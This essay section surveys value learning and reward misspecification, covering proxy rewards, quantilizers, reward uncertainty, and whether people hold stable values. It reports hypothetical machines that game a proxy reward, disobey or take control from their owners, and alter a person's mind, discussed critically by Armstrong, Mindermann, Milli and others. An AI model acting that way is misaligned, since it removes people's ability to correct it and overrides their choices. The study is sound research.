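If the learned reward function is reliable only for familiar behaviour, a machine can stay close to that behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested this with reward functions that were reasonable stand-ins for the true ones under an ordinary starting policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, the stand-in was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. A machine that maximised average speed had its cars block the slip roads, so motorway traffic moved freely while everyone else waited indefinitely.

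The researchers then added a penalty for reaching situations or taking actions that were unusual under the starting policy. The table gives the true reward in three of their five environments, with traffic and glucose rewards in thousands.

| Environment | Starting policy | Stand-in, no penalty | Stand-in, best penalty | True reward function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
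| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

With the best type and strength of penalty for each environment, the machine achieved over 80% of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin, and about 20% in the pandemic. The best penalty was judged by the true reward, which a real designer wouldn't know.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The bound gets weaker as the machine spends more time in situations that were rare under the starting policy, and it doesn't apply at all if the machine does something the starting policy never did. This is a problem for ambitious value learning. The short-sighted walker never goes from junction 1 to café B, so a machine relying on this guarantee could never take the one walk that would improve on the walker's choice.

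*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a related safeguard for language models, a penalty for answers unfamiliar to the reward model. In that paper, the penalty made choosing the best of many answers more robust, but it too discourages anything new.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits optimisation directly. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market but whose goal leaves out the harm of a crash. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as what people tend to do. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution, so if the average hidden harm there is k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q.

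In the trap example, when the base is the whole population of options, the average true value of the choice depends on q as follows.

| Quantilizer picks from | Average true value of its choice |
| --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 1.1 |
| Top 5% | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | −10 |

The top 5% is a good choice here, although a machine that took the best of 1,000 would average 2.3 if there were no traps. The designer needs some idea of how common the traps are to choose q well.

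The guarantee also assumes that the estimate leaves out harms but not benefits. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if the estimate could leave out unlimited amounts of either, only exact imitation would have a guarantee. According to *when to use quantilization*, this is the realistic assumption for a fully general task, because actions can have complicated effects far into the future. Quantilizers are more promising for tasks where doing somewhat better than people is enough.

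Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and full optimisation in three simulated games. The quantilizers beat full optimisation in all three. They clearly beat imitation only in a hopping game, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. They may have done worse because they learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal procedure.

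### Uncertainty about the reward function

Perhaps a machine that knows it might be wrong would be more careful. Shah argues in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that this doesn't solve the basic problem. A machine that isn't sure which reward function is right judges each policy by its average value over the possibilities. Because value is a sum of rewards, this is the same as its value under a single, averaged reward function:

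Σ P(R) × J(π under R) = J(π under Σ P(R) R)

Once the machine has all the evidence it can get, the probabilities stop changing, and it maximises that one function.

In the café town, suppose the machine assigns equal probability to the walker being short-sighted and to each step being tiring enough to subtract 3.5. From junction 1, café B is worth 10 if the walker is short-sighted and −0.5 if steps are tiring, an average of 4.75. Café A is worth 4 or 0.5, an average of 2.25. If the machine could find out which explanation is true, the expected value would rise to 5.25, so it should ask if asking subtracts no more than 0.5. If it can't learn any more, it goes to B. Both explanations fit everything the walker does at the two junctions, so watching the walker there won't help.

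Uncertainty is still useful while the machine can learn more. Averaging protects people from errors that the machine considers possible, but it doesn't help if the machine gives the true reward function zero probability. The average also depends on the units of each reward function. Multiplying every reward in one hypothesis by 1,000 gives that hypothesis 1,000 times as much influence, so an unlikely hypothesis can determine what the machine does.

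### Changing people instead of serving them

Armstrong and Mindermann show how such a hypothesis could lead a machine to interfere with someone's mind. They imagine a machine that can either choose a new goal and make a person pursue it perfectly, or leave the person alone. The machine assigns a small probability ε to the altered person really valuing the new goal, and the remaining probability to the person's values staying the same.

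Suppose the person plans perfectly. Leaving them alone has an expected value of V, the most that their present values allow. Altering them has an expected value of

ε × (value of the new goal, perfectly pursued) + (1 − ε) × (value of the new behaviour by the old values)

The machine can choose a new goal that is very easy to satisfy and barely affects what the person cared about before. Suppose rewards go up to 100, V is 60 and ε is 1%. If the altered person would score 100 by the new goal and 59.8 by the old values, altering them is worth 60.2, which is more than V, so the machine does it. If they would score only 20 by the old values, altering them is worth 20.8, so the machine leaves them alone. When rewards are limited and ε is small, the machine therefore has a reason to make only changes that lower the score by the old values slightly. Without a limit on rewards, it could justify almost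 anything. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward outweighs a tiny probability.

If the person plans badly, the machine can score higher by altering them even without the unlikely hypothesis. The short-sighted walker gets 4 from junction 1, but would get 10 if altered to pursue their own values perfectly. The machine therefore scores higher by rewiring the walker's brain than by leaving it alone, even if it has learned their taste in cafés exactly.

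This example depends partly on the set-up, which doesn't let the machine tell the walker about café B. The reward function also doesn't penalise altering the walker. Most people would presumably object to being altered, and a correct reward function would include that objection. But people rarely get the chance to accept or refuse brain surgery that would improve their planning, so their behaviour provides little evidence of how strongly they would object. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model has no concept of mental integrity or self-determination. They define overriding someone's values as putting the person in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. By that definition, a machine that could make someone perfectly rational but doesn't is also overriding their values.

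### When to disobey an irrational person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a gentler version of the case for acting against people's choices. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. In each round of the paper's model, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot uses all the orders so far to infer what the person values, then decides whether to obey the latest one.

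The best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, if its model of the person is correct. It obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. The noisier the orders, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their own conclusion the darker side of this argument. If a robot serves irrational people best by sometimes disobeying them, it might serve them better still by taking control away from them. Both conclusions assume that the person makes mistakes and that the robot knows what they value. But a robot that disobeys leaves the person unchanged and able to give another order, whereas one that alters the person may remove the only source of correction.

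The second premise is the weak one. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend giving the robot too many features rather than too few.

They also found that a robot that adopts whichever reward function makes the orders most probable should nearly always agree with the first order it gets. So it can obey for ten rounds and check whether the values it would infer from each order alone support that order. If they often don't, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm in the long run when none were missing. But the simulated people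 made only random errors, so the experiment didn't test whether the check would detect someone who reliably neglects the future.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models likewise gives the highest priority to not undermining human oversight, because a model's values may be flawed.

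## Whether people have values of the kind to be learned

Even a perfect model of human error would be useless if people had no underlying values. Ambitious value learning describes a person as a planner applied to a reward function. The café town example made this description true by stipulating that café B was worth 10. For real people, Christiano calls it an optimistic assumption. He can imagine cognitive science progressing far enough to reveal what someone wants, but he thinks scientists are much more likely to report that his question wasn't well defined.

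In that case he would use people's behaviour to guide a process of deliberation, and let the outcome define what they value. This doesn't require the values to exist beforehand.

People might also have values that never affect what they do. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined an agent with two desires, only one of which can influence its behaviour. Nobody could learn the other desire, even from a complete record of the agent's policy. The reader thought people could be like this, since they stop themselves from acting on some desires or even mentioning them. Another reader suspected that a desire nobody ever acts on is only a pretence.

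### A different life, different values

Wei Dai objected that if Shah's idealised learner gave someone false memories of a different life, they would become a different person with different values, so the learner couldn't build one complete and consistent utility function from what it observed. Shah suggested starting with the person as they are now, with their real memories, and adding false memories only of later events.

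Shah acknowledged that some people would find that starting point arbitrary, and it would still leave open how a person's goals develop. The goals someone settles on after reflection may depend on which convincing moral arguments they happen to hear. Shah thought that this problem, if serious, dooms every plan to find the true human utility function, not just ambitious value learning. Dai was less pessimistic, and proposed learning values only from the lives people would choose to live while working out their values. Another reader hoped that the goals a person could end up with would at least cluster around what already matters most to them.

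Shah also described a way to define a target for people whose values are inconsistent. It involves ranking every sequence of actions and finding a utility function that makes the best one optimal. Such a function is easy to construct, for example by scoring the best sequence 1 and all the others 0. So the target exists as long as the ranking does, even if the person's own choices contradict each other.

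But everything depends on the ranking. The reader who had hoped for clusters replied that much of the ranking would require difficult judgement calls, and that whoever made them would worry about getting them wrong by a standard nobody could properly describe. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. He assumed that there is some best way to make the calls, though it needn't be independent of human judgement. This position is coherent, but it replaces the question of what someone values with the question of what would be best, and a person who doubts that the first has a definite answer may well doubt that the second does.

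A similar regress arises when someone revises their deepest values. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard, which would then be the real final value. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose goal is to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. The machine can keep revising its beliefs about the contents while its goal stays the same. Ambitious value learning treats a person's values like the contents of that envelope, which works only if those values are already settled.

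### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

Some psychological evidence suggests that people make up some of their values as they go along. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

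| Product | Average price offered, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price offered, highest fifth of numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the same person can evidently value an item at $10 or $30 depending on historical accidents. Yet over 95% of the students tested valued a keyboard above a trackball, and a rare wine above an average one. They seemed to know how similar products compared, but not how much money any of them was worth.

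To test whether the students just didn't know the products well enough, Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant high-pitched sound to 132 people, then asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named their own price for hearing more of the same sound. People who had considered 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents wanted 60. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, although by then the listeners knew exactly what they were pricing. Within each group, prices rose steadily with the length of the sound.

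The order of the questions affected prices too. In another experiment, people who priced a ten-minute sound first wanted $5.16, while those who priced it after two shorter ones wanted $7.15. The participants also ranked the sound against annoyances such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. Their social security numbers had changed their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking.

These effects may be unusually large. In 2012, the economists Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried the same manipulation on ordinary goods and found only very weak anchoring.

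Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision within the range becomes a precedent for later ones. A learner that observed one student only after that first decision would infer a consistent reward function and have no evidence that its scale came from an identity number.

Even if we treat that number's influence as an error, removing it doesn't give us a correct price. In the sound experiment, a group that hadn't considered any price wanted 44 cents on average. But they had just studied a chart of possible payments between 5 cents and a dollar, which could easily have influenced them too.

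If people have only a range, they have some of what a reward function needs. They can rank similar things but have no exact rate for trading them for money. A machine often needs such rates, as it did when each step towards a café carried a penalty.

### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Economists have had the same argument about their own attempts to correct people's mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises preference purification, a common method that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes.

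One version of it closely resembles ambitious value learning. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor fits a model to the answers that includes distorted probabilities and an exaggerated fear of losses, replaces the distortions with neutral parameter values, and uses the corrected model to choose. The doctor is inferring a planner and a reward function, then replacing the planner with an optimal one.

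Infante and colleagues argue that separating what people want from their mistakes in reasoning treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists can explain the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences would be consistent. They also find it surprising that behavioural economists would assume such an agent, since behavioural economics began with the discovery that people don't think that way.

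Infante and colleagues' main example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find out what Joe really prefers, we might ask what he would choose with unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control. They call this version of Joe SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he makes no mistake in reasoning by taking it. So removing all of Joe's limitations may not produce a stable preference.

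Even where a choice pattern breaks a rule, it can be unclear which choice is the mistake. In a version of the Allais paradox, people choose between these gambles:

- In the first situation, they can have $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

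Many people take the certain money in the first situation and the 10% chance in the second. If people maximise the expected value of a utility function u, no u fits both choices. If u(nothing) is set to zero, the better option in both situations depends on whether 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory that forbids this pattern, at first chose it himself. He asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he changed his answer in the second situation and felt he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only added a third choice and decided to trust it more than the others. Someone else could keep the second answer and change the first.

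The doctor's method would explain the original pattern as a distortion of the probabilities. But people in these experiments know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just told them. They choose *as if* they held false beliefs, but they don't hold them. The same objection applies to the error models in inverse reinforcement learning, where a planner that fits someone's behaviour may not describe any mistake the person makes.

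Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a household that buys from the more expensive one has presumably made a mistake. They also don't object to a doctor building a consistent model of the patient to reach a decision, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered preferences that already existed. They call this kind of modelling *regularisation*.

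Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they reason. Purified preferences could then be those someone ought to have, given what they care about, even if no part of their mind contains them yet.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants nearly all of this but still thinks purification fails. Her example is someone looking for a flat who cares about its size, the commute and being near nature.

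| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The person prefers flat D to C, E to D and C to E, because in each comparison the preferred flat is better in two respects out of three. If rationality requires them to break this circle, they could do so by giving up any one of the three preferences, and perhaps neither the rules of rationality nor their own concerns determine which. Until they decide, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would probably rate the flats about equal and treat each of the person's firm preferences as random error.

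### Welfare without true preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for people without deciding whether they have true utility functions. They write

x P* y

if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. Where choices conflict, the criterion gives no verdict.

P* can't run in a circle, however erratic someone's choices are. Suppose that x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and that the person has to choose one of the three. They can't choose y, because x is available. They also can't choose z, because y is available, or x, because z is available. That leaves nothing they can choose, so the circle is impossible.

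Suppose that one student would pay up to $16 for the keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Whatever the number, the student would take the keyboard over $10, and $60 over the keyboard. A machine could act on those two judgements. Between $16 and $56, the student's choice depends on the number, so the machine would have no consistent judgement to act on. This gap narrows as the number's influence shrinks, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion approaches the ordinary one as inconsistencies of this kind disappear.

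Asking people which of their choices to trust can't settle a conflict neutrally, because their answer is another choice. The person who sets off for the vegetarian café and stops for a doughnut could tell us in the morning whether to trust the morning's plan or the decision at the shop door. But they would be making that choice in the morning, far from the doughnuts. Bernheim and Rangel add that we could then ask whether to trust the answer, and there would be no logical place to stop.

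This caution is a problem for a machine meant to choose better than people do. By design, P* never contradicts a choice that counts as evidence, so no outcome can be unambiguously better than one the person would choose from the same options. The machine can improve on someone's choices only if it first disregards some of them as evidence.

Bernheim and Rangel would disregard choices made while misunderstanding the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know traffic comes from the right. The short-sighted walker is a similar case. P* can't rank the cafés until we disregard the choice at junction 1, where the walker couldn't see café B. That leaves only the preference for B, and the machine can lead the walker there without assuming any numbers. The machine still needs evidence about what the walker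 could see and the normative assumption that such a choice shouldn't count.

Infante and colleagues consider this method similar to purification, because it throws out choices that came from faulty reasoning. Thoma thinks it avoids her objection, since it can leave options unranked. She seems to be right, because the method doesn't require the remaining choices to be consistent with each other.

The missing verdicts matter more the more often a machine needs them. A reader of Shah's essay cited the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that huge gains are possible by the standards of all human value systems, despite their conflicts. If so, a machine could do a great deal of good before it reached the disputed cases. But a city planner would reach them quickly, since a new road usually benefits some people at the expense of others.

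### Interpreting people charitably

In the 1970s, the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis studied a version of the inference problem called *radical interpretation*. They asked how an interpreter could work out what a complete stranger believes, wants and means. The interpreter has to assign all three together, because different combinations can explain the same action, as they did for Alice's call at poker.

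Both philosophers relied on a *principle of charity*. For Davidson, this meant assuming that the stranger is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis asked what someone with the stranger's evidence and upbringing ought to believe and want, which allows for understandable mistakes. He separately required that the beliefs and desires attributed to the stranger give good reasons for the stranger's actions.

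These principles would rule out most of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange explanations:

- The walker who longs for the pit and always does the opposite of what would get them there has a desire that no ordinary upbringing would produce, and no good reason for any step.
- The planner that ignores its reward function gives the walker no reasons at all.
- The greedy pair gives the walker a reason for each step, but the reason is a basic desire to make exactly that move. Lewis later gave a similar example of what charity excludes, a desire for long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks.

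We can't use the principle of charity to tell whether a walker is short-sighted or finds each step tiring, because both kinds of person are understandable. We also can't use it to work out what the keyboard is worth to the student.

Too much charity would also defeat the purpose. An interpreter determined to see people as rational could always treat a mistake as a preference, for instance by deciding that the walker likes cafés to be close. Lewis's version is safer, but someone still has to judge which mistakes are understandable. Because the interpreter sets the standard, a person with unusual values may look like an ordinary person who makes many errors.

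Davidson and Lewis disagreed about what it would mean if several interpretations passed every test. Davidson compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. He thought there was no further fact about the person for the interpreter to miss. Lewis thought that two perfect but different solutions would only prove that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

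Davidson's comparison applies to two reward functions that differ only in their units, but not to the tired walker and the short-sighted one, because a machine would take them to different cafés. If there were no further fact about which walker it was serving, the machine's designers would have to choose one themselves.

### Preferences as a target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, who led the work on the learner that models people as replanning, later questioned the goal of inferring what people want. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argue that preferences are a poor stand-in for values. A preference records that someone would choose one option over another but leaves out the reasons, such as a belief that the other option would be unkind. Using a single utility function also assumes that people can weigh all their values against each other, though some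 may have no common measure.

They also deny that rational agents have to maximise expected utility. Even if they did, expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones, so a machine could serve cruel preferences perfectly. They would align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and have everyone the system affects negotiate those standards. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues on related grounds that a highly capable AI shouldn't have a utility function. He points to impossibility theorems in ethics that arise when people pursue several goals they can't reduce to one.

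A traditional defence of utility functions is that people without consistent preferences can be exploited. The person looking for a flat might pay a euro to swap C for D, another to swap D for E, and a third to swap E for C, ending up back in flat C three euros poorer. This is a good argument against acting on circular preferences, but it doesn't prove that everyone needs a complete ranking. Infante and colleagues mention an agent that never trades. Nobody can exploit it this way, but what it keeps depends on what it started with, so no fixed ranking of the options explains its choices.

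A better defence is that a machine has to act even when people's values don't determine what it should do. A program that runs the bus garage has to decide how much to spend on preventing one more breakdown. Its maintenance schedule will imply a price for breakdowns even if nobody sets one. If that price varies from bus to bus for no reason, the garage could prevent more breakdowns for the same money. An explicit utility function makes such waste easier to find, and it lets people see the price and argue about it.

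Standards for the machine's role don't remove the need for such numbers. "Run a safe and affordable bus service" is a reasonable standard, but somebody still has to decide how much money a given gain in safety is worth. The people who negotiate the standard will draw on their own preferences, including some they form during the negotiation. They could agree on a firm limit, such as a maximum mileage for every engine, and leave the rest to the superintendent. That would require much less agreement than a complete reward function, but it would also give the machine less to optimise.

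This defence supports utility functions as tools for making decisions, but it doesn't show that the superintendent had a price for breakdowns in mind before anyone asked him. If he had none, a learner could still infer one from his repair records, and a machine that treated that number as his true value would act on a price he had never set.
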